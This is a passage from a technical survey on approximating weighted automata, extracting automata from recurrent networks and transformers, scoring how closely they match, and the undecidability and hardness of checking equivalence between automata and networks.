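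The construction's error is exactly σ₂. Adding a function without poles inside the unit circle does not change the Hankel matrix, and with a suitable addition, the difference between the old function and the new one has absolute value σ₂ at every point of the circle. The spectral norm cannot exceed the largest of these absolute values, by a theorem of Zeev Nehari, and it cannot be lower than σ₂, by Eckart and Young's theorem.

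Lacroce and colleagues use this construction to derive formulas for the new automaton's weights, and evaluating these formulas takes cubic time. They assume that every eigenvalue of the transition matrix has absolute value below 1, which is true for minimal probabilistic automata over one letter.

The theorem does not guarantee that the best approximation is a probability distribution. For the mixture, its values sum to 0.992. *Optimal Spectral-Norm Approximate Minimization of Weighted Finite Automata* (Balle, Lacroce and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a larger distortion. Its two-state automaton gives aⁿ the probability (3/4)(1/2)ⁿ when n is even and 0 when n is odd, and has singular values 4/5 and 1/5. The best one-state approximation has a loop weight of 0, so it gives every non-empty string the value 0. It gives the empty string 0.8 instead of the true probability, 0.75, which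 increases the error on that string but reduces the spectral norm of the whole difference.

### Removing states when there are several letters

The theorem's construction does not extend directly to larger alphabets. One could instead seek the k-state automaton with the smallest L2 distance, but this is a non-convex optimisation problem, and Balle and colleagues see little hope of solving it exactly and efficiently. They use an approximation based on a special form of the automaton, the singular value automaton, which they introduced in 2015.

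A change of basis leaves an automaton's string function unchanged but alters its Gramians. The singular value automaton uses a basis in which both Gramians are the same diagonal matrix, with the singular values σ₁ to σₙ on the diagonal. To find this basis, we factor each Gramian of a minimal automaton into a triangular matrix and its transpose, then compute the singular value decomposition of a product of the triangular factors. The even-length automaton in the example above already has this form, since both of its Gramians are diagonal with entries 4/5 and 1/5.

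Each state now has its own singular value, and we keep the k states with the largest ones. Removing states always leaves an automaton, so no string can end up with two values. The removed states also have little influence on the others. Balle and colleagues prove that a transition between two states has a weight of at most the square root of the ratio of their singular values, smaller to larger. For the mixture, this limits the weights between the two states to 0.10.

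Their main theorem says that the L2 distance between the original function and the shortened one is at most

√(σₖ₊₁² + … + σₙ²).

For example, removing two states with singular values 0.03 and 0.04 gives an L2 error of at most 0.05. The theorem does not bound the spectral norm of the error, which can be larger. The table below compares the two methods on the two distributions, with one state left in each case.

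| Distribution | Method | Value given to aⁿ | Spectral norm of the error | L2 error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixture of A and B | Adamyan, Arov and Krein | 0.5803 × 0.4152ⁿ | 0.0071 | 0.0071 |
| Mixture of A and B | removing a state | 0.5823 × 0.4117ⁿ | 0.0094 | 0.0065 |
| Even lengths only | Adamyan, Arov and Krein | 0.8 if n = 0, otherwise 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Even lengths only | removing a state | 0.75 if n = 0, otherwise 0 | 0.220 | 0.194 |

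In both cases, removing a state gives a smaller L2 error than the automaton that is best in the spectral norm, so that automaton need not be best in another distance. But Lacroce and colleagues point out that removing states does not guarantee the best result in any norm.

### The open problem for larger alphabets

The Gramians give the spectral norm for any alphabet, so we can measure how far apart two automata are. Finding the best k-state automaton is harder. Over one letter, a string is determined by its length, and joining two strings adds their lengths, so we can turn a string function into a function of one complex variable. With two letters, ab and ba are different strings, and the usual Fourier analysis behind the theorem no longer applies.

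In *Towards an AAK Theory Approach to Approximate Minimization in the Multi-Letter Case* (2022), Lacroce, Panangaden and Rabusseau replace the complex variable with one variable for each letter, where the order of multiplication matters. They show that the Hankel matrix of a weighted automaton then satisfies the conditions of a more general theorem, published by Gelu Popescu in 2003. Popescu's theorem guarantees that a best approximation exists, but its proof does not show how to construct one. The version that Lacroce and colleagues state also does not establish that the error equals the next singular value. Lacroce's 2022 doctoral thesis explored ways to make the proof constructive but did not settle whether this is possible. The problem was still open in 2023, when Lacroce and colleagues called it the most pressing direction for future work.

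Even without a way to construct the best k-state automaton, we can bound how much a given one could be improved. Eckart and Young's theorem holds for any alphabet, so no k-state automaton can have an error below σₖ₊₁. We can remove states from the singular value automaton, use Gramians to measure the spectral norm of the resulting error, and compare it with this lower limit. For the mixture, the error is 0.0094 and the limit is 0.0071, so even without the one-letter theorem we would know that no one-state automaton can reduce the error by more than about a quarter. If the error is far above the limit, we cannot tell whether a much better automaton exists or whether no k-state automaton comes close to the limit.

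### The case for this norm

Balle and colleagues want a norm that they can minimise reasonably efficiently, compute accurately and apply to different kinds of models, such as the recurrent networks from which researchers extract automata. The spectral norm meets the last requirement because it depends only on the function that a model computes on strings.

This is also true of the L1, L2 and total variation distances, so the better argument for the spectral norm is the link between rank and the number of states. That link gives a lower bound on the error of every automaton of a given size and, for a one-letter alphabet, a way to reach that bound.

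It is less clear whether a small spectral norm means that an automaton is a good imitation in practice. Lacroce and colleagues say they do not know how the norm compares with behavioural distances or with measures from language processing, such as the word error rate. They think a meaningful comparison requires an alphabet with more than one letter, and therefore an algorithm for that case, which is still open.

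Since a network has no transition matrices, we cannot compute Gramians for it. We can fill in a finite block of the difference matrix by querying the network and the automaton, but leaving out rows and columns cannot raise the largest singular value. For A and B, the block for the empty string and the string a gives 0.170, compared with 0.189 for the whole matrix. A finite block can therefore prove that an automaton is far from a network, but an upper bound on the distance requires information about the strings outside the block.

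## How are extracted automata checked against their networks?

Researchers usually check an extracted automaton by running it and the network on a sample of strings and scoring how well the outputs match. The score depends on how they choose the strings and what they count as a match.

### Queries and counterexamples

Many extraction methods build on L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning deterministic finite automata. The learner makes two kinds of query. A membership query returns the target's answer for one string. An equivalence query submits a complete hypothesis and returns either "correct" or a counterexample. Between equivalence queries, the learner fills in a finite block of the Hankel matrix, a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix. It treats prefixes with equal rows as the same state.

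We answer a membership query about a network by running the network on the string. Equivalence queries are harder, because no algorithm can answer them for all networks. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, approximate the answer with a second automaton, whose states are regions of the network's hidden vector space. They explore this automaton alongside the hypothesis from L*. When the two conflict, the method finds a string on which they give different answers and runs the network on it. If the hypothesis is wrong on that string, the string goes back to L* as a counterexample. Otherwise a region was too coarse, and a classifier splits it. The search ends when the two automata agree, but this does not prove that either of them agrees with the network.

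The first experiments used networks that accept or reject strings. For each of the seven Tomita languages, a standard set of small languages over 0 and 1, the method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds. Weiss and her co-authors also generated 54 random automata and trained a network on each. In 36 cases, the extracted automaton accepted the same strings as the original. They could check this exactly, since both were automata. One run stopped too early and returned a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly.

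They then compared their equivalence queries with random sampling. They trained two common types of recurrent network, a GRU and an LSTM, to recognise balanced parentheses with letters in between. Both networks classified all of their roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. Each extraction had a time limit of 400 seconds.

| Network | How equivalence queries were answered | Agreement with the network on training strings | Levels of nesting learned |
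| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRU | second automaton | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | random strings | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | second automaton | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | random strings | 94.19% | 3 |

Random strings are poor tests here because hardly any contain deep nesting. An automaton that handles only two levels of nesting fails on balanced strings with three, but only about one in three million random strings of length ten over this 28-symbol alphabet is balanced and has three levels. The directed search also found an unbalanced string that the GRU wrongly accepted.

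Another LSTM, trained to recognise simple email addresses, made no errors on its 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. The directed search found within seconds that it wrongly accepted "25.net" and "2hs.net", which contain no @ sign. Random sampling found no such error in 400 seconds. The counterexamples exposed faults that the test set had missed, even though the extraction failed and its 134-state automaton did little better than chance on the training strings.

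### Scoring probabilities

An automaton that only accepts or rejects strings cannot reproduce a language model's probabilities. *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata* (Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian, 2018) uses a method called spectral extraction to extract weighted automata without equivalence queries. The method samples a set of prefixes and a set of suffixes, runs the network on every combination, and enters the results in a block of the Hankel matrix. It then factors the block as in spectral learning, keeping only the r largest singular values, which gives an automaton with r states.

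Several measures are used to score an extracted automaton. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits required to encode a string using a model, so lower is better. The word error rate is the share of prefixes after which the automaton and the network have different most likely next symbols. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) compares their rankings of the next symbols. It takes the automaton's top k symbols, divides the network's probability for each by log₂(rank + 1), and sums the results. This sum is then divided by the same sum for the network's own top k, so a perfect score is 1. Suppose the network gives a, b and c the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the automaton ranks b first and a second. For k = 2 the NDCG is 0.86, while the word error rate counts the prefix as an error.

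The word error rate and NDCG use only the order of the automaton's probabilities. If a network gives heads a probability of 0.99 at every toss and an automaton gives it 0.51, the automaton gets a perfect score on both measures, even though the total variation distance between the two is 0.48 after one toss.

Ayache and his co-authors trained GRU networks on 48 synthetic problems from the PAutomaC competition, whose target machines have between 6 and 73 states. They also used two real data sets, one of English verbs spelled letter by letter and one of fuel-consumption readings from trucks. On all but two of the synthetic problems, the extracted automaton's perplexity was close to the network's. On the competition's test strings, the best NDCG for k = 5 was above 0.9 on 28 of the 47 problems they list and below 0.8 on 12. These scores are somewhat optimistic because the paper reports, for each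 problem, the setting that scored best on those same test strings.

The perplexity result on those strings is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares both models with the machine that generated the data. The automaton and the network can have equal perplexities because they fit that machine equally well, yet still differ from each other. On problem 34, the ratio of the two perplexities is 0.999, but no setting gives an NDCG above 0.58. A second test, on strings sampled from the network, compares the automaton with the network directly.

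Spectral extraction can also produce negative values, which have no logarithm, so Ayache and his co-authors replaced them with 10⁻³⁰ when computing perplexity. On the truck data, this affected more than 40% of the test strings for the largest automata. They argue that the network must also give these strings very low probabilities, since the perplexity would otherwise be enormous. In *Distillation of Weighted Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks using a Spectral Approach* (2020), Eyraud and Ayache extended the experiments to 62 data sets and again judged the automata good approximations.

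### Equivalence queries for weighted automata

Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2019), in *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*, brought equivalence queries to weighted automata. They use regression to learn a function that maps the network's hidden vectors to the automaton's state vectors. They then search for counterexamples, which are strings on which the two outputs differ by at least 0.05. The search prioritizes strings whose mapped vectors are far from those already checked, and stops extending a string once it has checked enough strings with nearby vectors. Because the search may never end, in practice it stops and accepts the automaton when the next candidate is longer than 20 letters. Marzouk and de la Higuera point out that the method has no theoretical guarantee.

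Okudono and his co-authors trained LSTMs on the outputs of random weighted automata, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The automata extracted by their regression method had a mean square error of 0.00044 on average, or a typical error of about 0.02. A plain breadth-first search for counterexamples did about as well in the same time, with 0.00042. The regression method had a clearer advantage when the training strings excluded certain patterns. The extracted automata ran about 1,300 times as fast as the networks.

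Mean square error suits these outputs but would be misleading for the probabilities of long strings. In our example, one automaton generates 20-letter strings starting with a, and the other generates 20-letter strings starting with b. They have no string in common, but the squared error on any string is less than 4 × 10⁻¹².

*Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) avoids this problem by comparing next-symbol probabilities. It uses a version of L* that extracts deterministic probabilistic automata. Since a network can produce a different distribution after every prefix, the method treats two rows of the L* table as equal if no entry differs by more than a tolerance t, usually 0.1. With this tolerance, 0.10 matches 0.18 and 0.18 matches 0.26, but 0.10 does not match 0.26. The method therefore has to form groups of prefixes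 in which every pair matches.

For every prefix in the table, the finished automaton's next-symbol probabilities are within t of the network's. For other prefixes, the only evidence of agreement comes from the equivalence query, which draws up to 500 strings from the network and the automaton and checks each of their prefixes. If every prefix passes, the method accepts the automaton.

The networks in these experiments were two-layer LSTMs, some trained on data from small automata and others on data from SPiCe, a competition in predicting the next symbol. For some of these networks, the table gives word error rates, including those of n-gram models built from samples.

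| Training data | Queries and counterexamples | Spectral | n-gram |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine-state automaton | 0 | 0 | 0.129 |
| SPiCe 1 (synthetic) | 0.093 | 0.319 | 0.337 |
| SPiCe 2 (synthetic) | 0.080 | 0.263 | 0.278 |
| SPiCe 4 (English verbs) | 0.301 | 0.453 | 0.099 |
| SPiCe 9 | 0.503 | 0.303 | 0.123 |
| SPiCe 14 | 0.442 | 0.531 | 0.079 |

The query method recovered the nine-state automaton's structure exactly and did best on most of the small synthetic languages. On the natural data, n-grams did much better than either kind of extraction, but they are hardly readable as summaries of a network, since the best one for English verbs has 186,601 table entries.

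In the SPiCe experiments, the equivalence query accepted an automaton only once, on SPiCe 1 with a tolerance of 0.1. That automaton had a single state and a word error rate of 0.376. The word error rate of 0.093 in the table comes from a 152-state automaton extracted with a tolerance of 0.05. The query can therefore accept a poor automaton when the tolerance is too large.

### Transformers and language-model agents

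Weiss et al.'s query method needs only a model's outputs, so it also applies to transformers. *Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes a 2024 method that treats a transformer as a black box, approximates its behaviour with a deterministic continuous-state automaton, and then converts that automaton into a finite one.

Agarwal and colleagues apply spectral extraction to a one-layer transformer and propose checking the automaton with the statistical test mentioned earlier, their "certificate of abstraction", which needs only samples from the model. For the extraction, they treat attention, which computes a weighted average, as a recurrent network that updates the weighted sum and the sum of the weights one symbol at a time. The weights depend on the query at the last position, so each position needs its own pass. They then fill in a Hankel block for all prefixes and suffixes up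 to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments), a limit of two tokens already gives 2.5 billion rows.

Some recent work measures agreement much more loosely. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) starts from known automata and trains transformers to imitate them. A predicted symbol counts as correct if the automaton gives it any positive probability. The transformers reached 100% on two languages and at most 98.3% on a third. A model could score 100% by always predicting the same permitted symbol, even if its probabilities were far from the automaton's.

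Other researchers judge an automaton by its usefulness. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds small finite-state machines from records of language-model agents' steps. The paper uses these machines to predict an agent's next step, predict failures and stop failing runs early. It also uses them as a memory of earlier workflows, and this memory outperformed an existing method on all eight data sets. These results show that the machines capture something useful about the agents, but they don't measure how closely the machines match the agents' probabilities.

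Comparing an automaton with a large language model also requires a common alphabet. The automaton may read characters, whereas the model generates tokens, and many token sequences can spell the same text. The text's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all those sequences. In *Transducing Language Models*, Snæbjarnarson, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) organise this sum using finite-state machines that translate one kind of string into another. They give an exact algorithm for certain translations and an approximation that takes less computation. In their tests, they converted token models into models over bytes and over words, and a DNA model into one over amino acids.

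### What a sample can miss

Suppose a network and an automaton differ only on strings whose total probability is 1 in 10,000 under the sampling distribution. The chance that 1,000 samples include none of these strings is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one, we need about 30,000 samples.

A "probably approximately correct" guarantee limits how often an automaton that has passed random tests will probably fail. If an automaton fails on more than a share ε of the strings in a distribution, it passes m independent tests from that distribution with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). With m = ln(1/δ)/ε samples, this probability is at most δ. If an automaton passes a single equivalence query of 500 samples, we can therefore say with 95% confidence (δ = 5%) that it fails on at most about 0.6% of strings from the sampled distribution.

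L* may make many equivalence queries, and each one risks accepting a bad automaton. To keep the total risk below δ, we can allow a risk of δ/2 for the first query, δ/4 for the second and so on. With δ = 5% and ε = 1%, the first query then needs 369 samples and the tenth needs 993.

The guarantee covers only the distribution we sample from. If someone uses the network on different inputs, the rare strings may become common. The email network made no mistakes on its test set, but a user who typed addresses without an @ sign would have found its errors quickly.

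The guarantee also depends on what counts as a failure. If the network and the automaton are both consistent and agree exactly on the probability of each string outside a set, they must also give the set itself the same total probability. If this total is at most ε, so is the total variation distance. But a test that allows a tolerance at each step gives no such bound. The fair coin and the 0.6 coin from our earlier example differ by 0.1 at every toss, so they pass every test with t = 0.1, although they can be told apart almost perfectly from 1,000 tosses.

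### Comparing two extracted automata

The basis method, the product construction and the Gramians work with transition matrices, so they can compare an automaton with a network only if the network is itself a weighted automaton in another form. Rabusseau, Li and Precup (2019) show in *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* that this holds in a special case. Second-order recurrent networks, which multiply the hidden vector and the input together, can compute exactly the same functions as weighted automata if their activation functions are linear.

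For other networks, we can still compare two automata that we have extracted. The triangle inequality then relates the result to the network. For a network N, automata X and Y, and any distance d that satisfies the inequality,

|d(N, X) − d(X, Y)| ≤ d(N, Y) ≤ d(N, X) + d(X, Y).

Suppose a compute-intensive test has shown that a 5,000-state automaton X is within 0.03 of the network in total variation distance. If a 50-state automaton Y is 0.01 from X, we know that Y is within 0.04 of the network without running the network again. If Y is 0.2 from X, it is at least 0.17 from the network. But without a bound on the distance between X and the network, the distance between X and Y gives no upper limit on Y's error.

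All the Lp distances and the spectral norm satisfy the triangle inequality, but relative entropy does not. For single tosses of three coins that land heads with probability 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the relative entropy is 0.14 from the first to the second, 0.09 from the second to the third, and 0.51 from the first to the third, which is more than twice the sum of the other two.

We can use the same inequality to compare two extraction methods. If the automata they extract from the same network are 0.1 apart, at least one is 0.05 or more from the network. Agreement between the methods is weaker evidence, because both automata may contain the same error.

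Okudono and his co-authors suggest using a bisimulation distance between extracted automata to tell how far apart two networks are, such as two checkpoints (copies of one network saved at different points in its training). If each automaton is within 0.02 of its checkpoint and the automata are 0.1 apart, the checkpoints are between 0.06 and 0.14 apart. If we only know that each automaton is within 0.06 of its checkpoint, the range is from 0 to 0.22, and we cannot tell whether training changed the network's distribution.

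### Choosing a size and deciding when to stop

Comparing automata can also help us choose the number of states. We can extract a large automaton, compute its singular values, and remove states until the bound on the L2 error reaches the most we are willing to add. Lacroce, Panangaden and Rabusseau (2021), in *Extracting Weighted Automata for Approximate Minimization in Language Modelling*, start from the network itself, but only for a one-letter alphabet. They approximate the network's Hankel matrix, which may have infinite rank, with matrices of increasing finite rank and apply the theorem of Adamyan, Arov and Krein to each. As the rank increases, the spectral-norm error approaches the smallest possible for the chosen number of states.

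If the target is a weighted automaton, query learning terminates. *Weighted automata are compact and actively learnable* (2020) shows that each counterexample raises the rank of the learner's table by one, so learning a target that needs n states takes at most n counterexamples. The basis method can supply these counterexamples, and it proves equivalence when none remain. If the target is a network whose Hankel matrix has infinite rank, the learner may keep receiving counterexamples indefinitely.

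In that case, extraction could stop when the distance between successive automata becomes small. This saves time when further counterexamples would change little, but a small distance does not show that the automaton is close to the network. Suppose a network generates strings with k levels of nested parentheses with probability 1/(k(k + 1)), and each counterexample adds one more level to the automaton. At level 100, the latest step adds a probability of about 0.0001, while the levels still missing have a total probability of about 0.01.

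An equivalence test between two extracted automata can also help improve them. If they differ, the basis method returns a shortest string on which they do. We then run the network on that string. At least one automaton must disagree with the network, which gives that automaton's learner a counterexample. Weiss and her co-authors used this idea in their search for deeply nested parentheses. If the weights are estimated, the difference on the shortest string may be a rounding error. It is then better to use the method for the L∞ distance to search for a string on which the automata differ by more than a chosen tolerance.

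## Can equivalence between an automaton and a network be decided?

No algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network and every weighted automaton, whether the two are equivalent, even if the automaton is always A, which has only one state. The proof treats a network as a computer that runs until its input string ends, and it relies on hidden units that can store numbers of any length. If each unit has a fixed number of bits, equivalence is decidable, but the known algorithms are far too slow for networks of a useful size.

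### A network that runs a program

In *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017), Chen, Gilroy and colleagues studied recurrent networks with one hidden layer, rational weights and ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. They built on Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag's 1995 theorem that a recurrent network can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory.

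The machine's memory consists of two stacks of bits, and a single hidden unit can hold a whole stack. It stores the stack as a base-4 fraction q, with the digit 1 for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1. A stack with 1 on top and 0 below it becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. Simple arithmetic is then enough to use the stack:

- To read the top bit, the network computes 4q − 2 and clips the result to between 0 and 1. If the top bit is 1, q is at least 3/4 and the result is 1. If it is 0, q is below 1/2 and the result is 0.
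- To add a bit b, the network replaces q with q/4 + (2b + 1)/4.
- To remove the top bit b, it replaces q with 4q − (2b + 1).

Two ReLU units can replace one clipped unit, which limits its output to between 0 and 1, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) gives the same output. Siegelmann and Sontag built a single network of 886 clipped units that can simulate every Turing machine, so fewer than 2,000 ReLU units are enough to do the same. That is a small network by modern standards.

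Siegelmann and Sontag's network could keep computing after reading its input. A language model cannot, because it has to give a probability for the next symbol at every step. Chen and colleagues therefore make the simulated machine take one step each time the network reads the letter a. The network uses its hidden units to compute a halting signal that is 1 at the step when the machine halts and 0 at all other steps.

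They first use this simulation to show that no algorithm can decide whether a network is consistent. While the machine runs, the network's stopping probability falls rapidly (0.119, 0.018, 0.0025 and so on). Once the machine halts, the stopping probability rises towards 1. The probabilities of all finite strings therefore add up to 1 if the machine halts, but only to about 0.14 if it runs forever.

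This rules out even rough approximations of the L1 distance for networks that may be inconsistent. Suppose an automaton gives the first few strings nearly the same values as the network would if the machine never halted, and gives all longer strings the value 0. Its L1 distance from the network is close to 0 if the machine runs forever and at least 0.86 if it halts.

The most probable string causes the same difficulty. If the machine halts, some string has a probability of at least 0.25, and otherwise no string has a probability above 0.12. Marzouk and de la Higuera infer that no algorithm can decide, for a general network, whether a given finite automaton accepts any string to which the network assigns a probability above a given threshold. This question might arise if the automaton describes forbidden outputs.

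Training does not guarantee consistency either. Chen and colleagues describe a two-layer network trained only on the string a. The gradient is zero, so training leaves the network unchanged, even though it has a probability of about 0.15 of never stopping.

### Equivalence with a one-state automaton

Marzouk and de la Higuera use the same kind of simulation to compare a network with an automaton. They start from the halting problem, which asks whether a given Turing machine ever halts on a given input. They encode the input as the contents of a stack in the initial hidden vector and use an alphabet with only the letter a.

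After each letter, the network computes one score for another a and one for the end marker. Their probabilities are proportional to 2 raised to these scores. (Networks normally use powers of e, but powers of 2 give simple fractions here.) The end marker's score is always 0, and the score for a is the halting signal.

While the machine runs, both scores are 0 and both probabilities are 1/2, just as in A. If the machine halts after T steps, the score for a is 1 after T letters. The probability of another a is then 2/3, and the probability of stopping is 1/3. The network therefore gives the string of T letters the value (1/2)^T × 1/3, whereas A gives it (1/2)^T × 1/2. So the network is equivalent to A exactly when the machine never halts, and an algorithm that decides equivalence would solve the halting problem.

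Chen and colleagues had used nearly the same network to prove that equivalence between two networks is undecidable. Their second network computes A's function, so the proof also applies to comparing a network with A. They also show that minimisation is undecidable, because the first network needs no hidden units exactly when the machine never halts. They say that equivalence is undecidable for nondeterministic weighted automata too, but this is not true for rational weights, where the basis method decides it.

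The basis method cannot handle these networks because it needs a bound on the number of states. If the machine halts after T steps, the network's function is 4/3 times A's on all strings longer than T. The network's Hankel matrix then has rank T + 2, so an automaton with T + 2 states computes the same function. If we knew that the rank was at most r, we could compare the network with an n-state automaton by checking all strings of fewer than r + n letters. But no algorithm can calculate such an r from the network's weights, because we would then know how long to wait for the machine to halt.

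Computing a distance that is zero only between equal functions would decide equivalence, so Marzouk and de la Higuera conclude that no algorithm can compute such a distance exactly between automata and general networks. This applies to every Lp distance, the total variation distance, the bisimulation distance and the spectral norm.

### Consistent networks

All the networks in the proof that equivalence is undecidable stop with probability at least 1/3 at every step, so they are consistent. Equivalence therefore remains undecidable even when the network is guaranteed to be consistent.

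If the machine halts after T steps, the total variation distance between the network and A is (1/2)^T/6, which is about 10⁻³¹ for T = 100. For any consistent network, we can approximate this distance as closely as we like by listing strings, but we cannot always tell whether a distance that looks like zero is exactly zero. This makes no practical difference to someone who wants to use the automaton in place of the network.

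Marzouk and de la Higuera prove a similar positive result for the L∞ distance. Given a consistent network, a consistent automaton and a number c above zero, it is decidable whether the two differ by more than c on some string. The algorithm lists strings as it does for two automata. For two automata, the equivalence test gave a suitable c for finding the exact distance. No such test exists for a network, so we have to choose c ourselves, and a "no" answer does not tell us whether the network and the automaton are equivalent.

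The list can also be extremely long. Chen and colleagues prove that no computable function of a consistent network's size bounds the length of its most probable string. That string can be very long when the stopping probability stays tiny for many steps. But if the hidden units are bounded, as sigmoid units are, the scores are bounded too, and the stopping probability never falls below some positive number. This makes the network consistent and limits how many strings we have to list. For example, if the stopping probability is always at least 0.01, strings of 917 or more letters have a total probability below 0.0001.

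### Strings of limited length

We could instead ask whether an automaton and a network agree on all strings of at most m letters. This is decidable for any network whose values we can compute exactly, because only finitely many strings need checking. But Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that the problem is EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it can exist.

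The proof uses the same network, asks whether the machine halts within m steps, and depends on writing m in binary. A million has only 20 binary digits, but checking the network on strings of up to a million letters means simulating a million steps, and each additional digit doubles that number. If m were instead written as m separate marks, the input would be at least m symbols long, so running the network for m steps would not take time exponential in the input's length. Over a one-letter alphabet, there would also be only m + 1 strings to check.

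With two letters, the number of strings grows exponentially with their length, so the problem can be hard even when all the strings are short. Marzouk and de la Higuera show that it is NP-hard to decide whether a consistent network and a probabilistic automaton differ by more than c on some string of limited length. They start from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a formula such as

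(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₂ or x₃ or x₄).

A string of n bits represents an assignment to the n variables. The automaton chooses one of the formula's k clauses at random and tracks whether the bits so far satisfy it. At each step before it has generated n bits, it stops with probability 1/5 and generates 0 or 1 with probability 2/5 each. After n bits, it stops with probability 4/5 if they satisfy the chosen clause and 1/5 if they do not. The network stops with probability 1/5 at every step, regardless of the earlier bits.

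The two models agree on all strings shorter than n bits. If an n-bit string satisfies j of the k clauses, the automaton's value exceeds the network's by (2/5)ⁿ × (3/5) × j/k. The differences on longer strings are too small to matter. In the example, n is 4 and k is 2, so the largest difference is 0.0154 if some assignment satisfies both clauses, and at most 0.0077 otherwise. Deciding whether the models differ by more than 0.01 therefore solves the 3-SAT problem.

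The network always gives each letter a score of 1 and the end marker a score of 0. Marzouk and de la Higuera point out that two bits are enough for each number in the network, so the problem remains hard even at very low precision. But this network computes the same function as a one-state automaton. The difficulty comes from the automaton it is compared with, which has a separate path for every clause, so the proof shows again that ambiguous automata are hard to compare.

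Extracting only deterministic automata does not make the comparison easy, because the network can make it hard by itself. Chen and colleagues prove that finding the most probable string of polynomial length in a consistent network is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate that string's probability to any chosen accuracy. Finding the most probable string is easy for deterministic automata because each string has a single path. A network also performs only one computation for each string, but its nonlinear units let that computation check many conditions at once.

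### Networks with finite precision

Real networks store each number in a fixed number of bits. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits, enough for 12 base-4 digits, so a unit that holds a deeper stack loses the bits at the bottom. The undecidability proof therefore does not apply to real networks.

A recurrent network with D hidden units of k bits each has at most 2^(kD) different hidden vectors. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, observe that such a network is therefore a finite automaton with at most that many states. If the network is a language model, the hidden vector determines the probability of every next symbol, so the network is a deterministic weighted automaton. In principle, the basis method can compare it with an extracted automaton, but a network with 100 units of 16 bits could have 2¹⁶⁰⁰ states (about 10⁴⁸¹),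 which is too many for the method to be practical.

If the extracted automaton is also deterministic, the test needs much less memory. It can read a string letter by letter, storing only the network's current hidden vector and the automaton's current state. If both models are consistent, they are equivalent exactly when no string leads to a vector and a state with different next-symbol probabilities. An algorithm can search for such a string in polynomial memory by guessing the letters, as for true/false automata, but it may still have to go through an astronomical number of combinations of vector and state.

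Rounding can also make it unclear which function the network computes. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that the result of adding floating-point numbers can depend on the order of addition. Exact equivalence is therefore well defined only if the order is fixed.

If the context length is fixed, equivalence is decidable even if the network's precision is unlimited, because only finitely many strings fit in the context. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ strings of full length, too many to check one by one.

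### Transformers

Most results on transformers are about whether a given transformer that accepts or rejects strings accepts any string at all. This is a special case of the equivalence problem, since a transformer that accepts nothing is equivalent to a one-state automaton that rejects everything. We can also turn such a transformer into a language model whose next-symbol scores are all 0, except that the end marker's score is positive whenever the transformer accepts the string so far. This model is equivalent to a one-state probabilistic automaton exactly when the transformer accepts nothing.

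*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that no algorithm can decide this for transformers with two attention layers. These transformers have no information about the positions of symbols, only their counts, but they can multiply the counts by averaging repeatedly. In a string with three a's, two b's and an end marker, averaging over all six positions gives the share of a's, 3/6. The next layer keeps this number at the two b's, replaces it with 0 elsewhere, and averages again. The result is (2 × 3/6)/6 = 6/36, which is the product of the two counts divided by the square of the length.

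A transformer that can compute products can test whether the counts in a string solve a given polynomial equation. It accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers. Deciding whether such a solution exists is Hilbert's tenth problem, which Krob used for min-plus automata. Two layers are enough because any polynomial equation can be rewritten as a system of quadratic equations.

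*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) shows that two layers also suffice for a more limited kind of transformer, which rounds all numbers to a fixed precision except inside attention. It attends only to the current and earlier positions, as in language models. These transformers correspond exactly to programs in C-RASP, a small language that can count symbols and compare sums of the counts but cannot multiply them.

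Here the string encodes the multiplication. To represent 2 × 3 = 6, it contains two x's followed by three copies of zzyZZY. The program checks that y and Y alternate. At each y, it also checks that the number of z's so far minus the number of Z's equals the number of x's, and at each Y that the numbers of z's and Z's so far are equal. All these checks are linear, but in any string that passes them, the number of z's is the number of x's times the number of y's. Separators join several equations into one string, and further checks ensure that each variable has the same value in every equation.

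As with min-plus automata, no computable function of the two programs' sizes bounds the length of the shortest string on which they differ. Otherwise we could decide equivalence by checking every string no longer than the bound.

Rounding inside attention as well makes the problem decidable. A uniform average over n positions gives each position a weight of 1/n, which rounds to zero when n is large enough, so these transformers can count only up to a limit. Yang and colleagues prove that if two of them differ, they differ on some string of at most exponential length. Strings of that length are sometimes necessary. A one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can accept exactly the strings with at least 2^p a's. For p = 16, only strings of at least 65,536 letters can distinguish it from an automaton that rejects everything.

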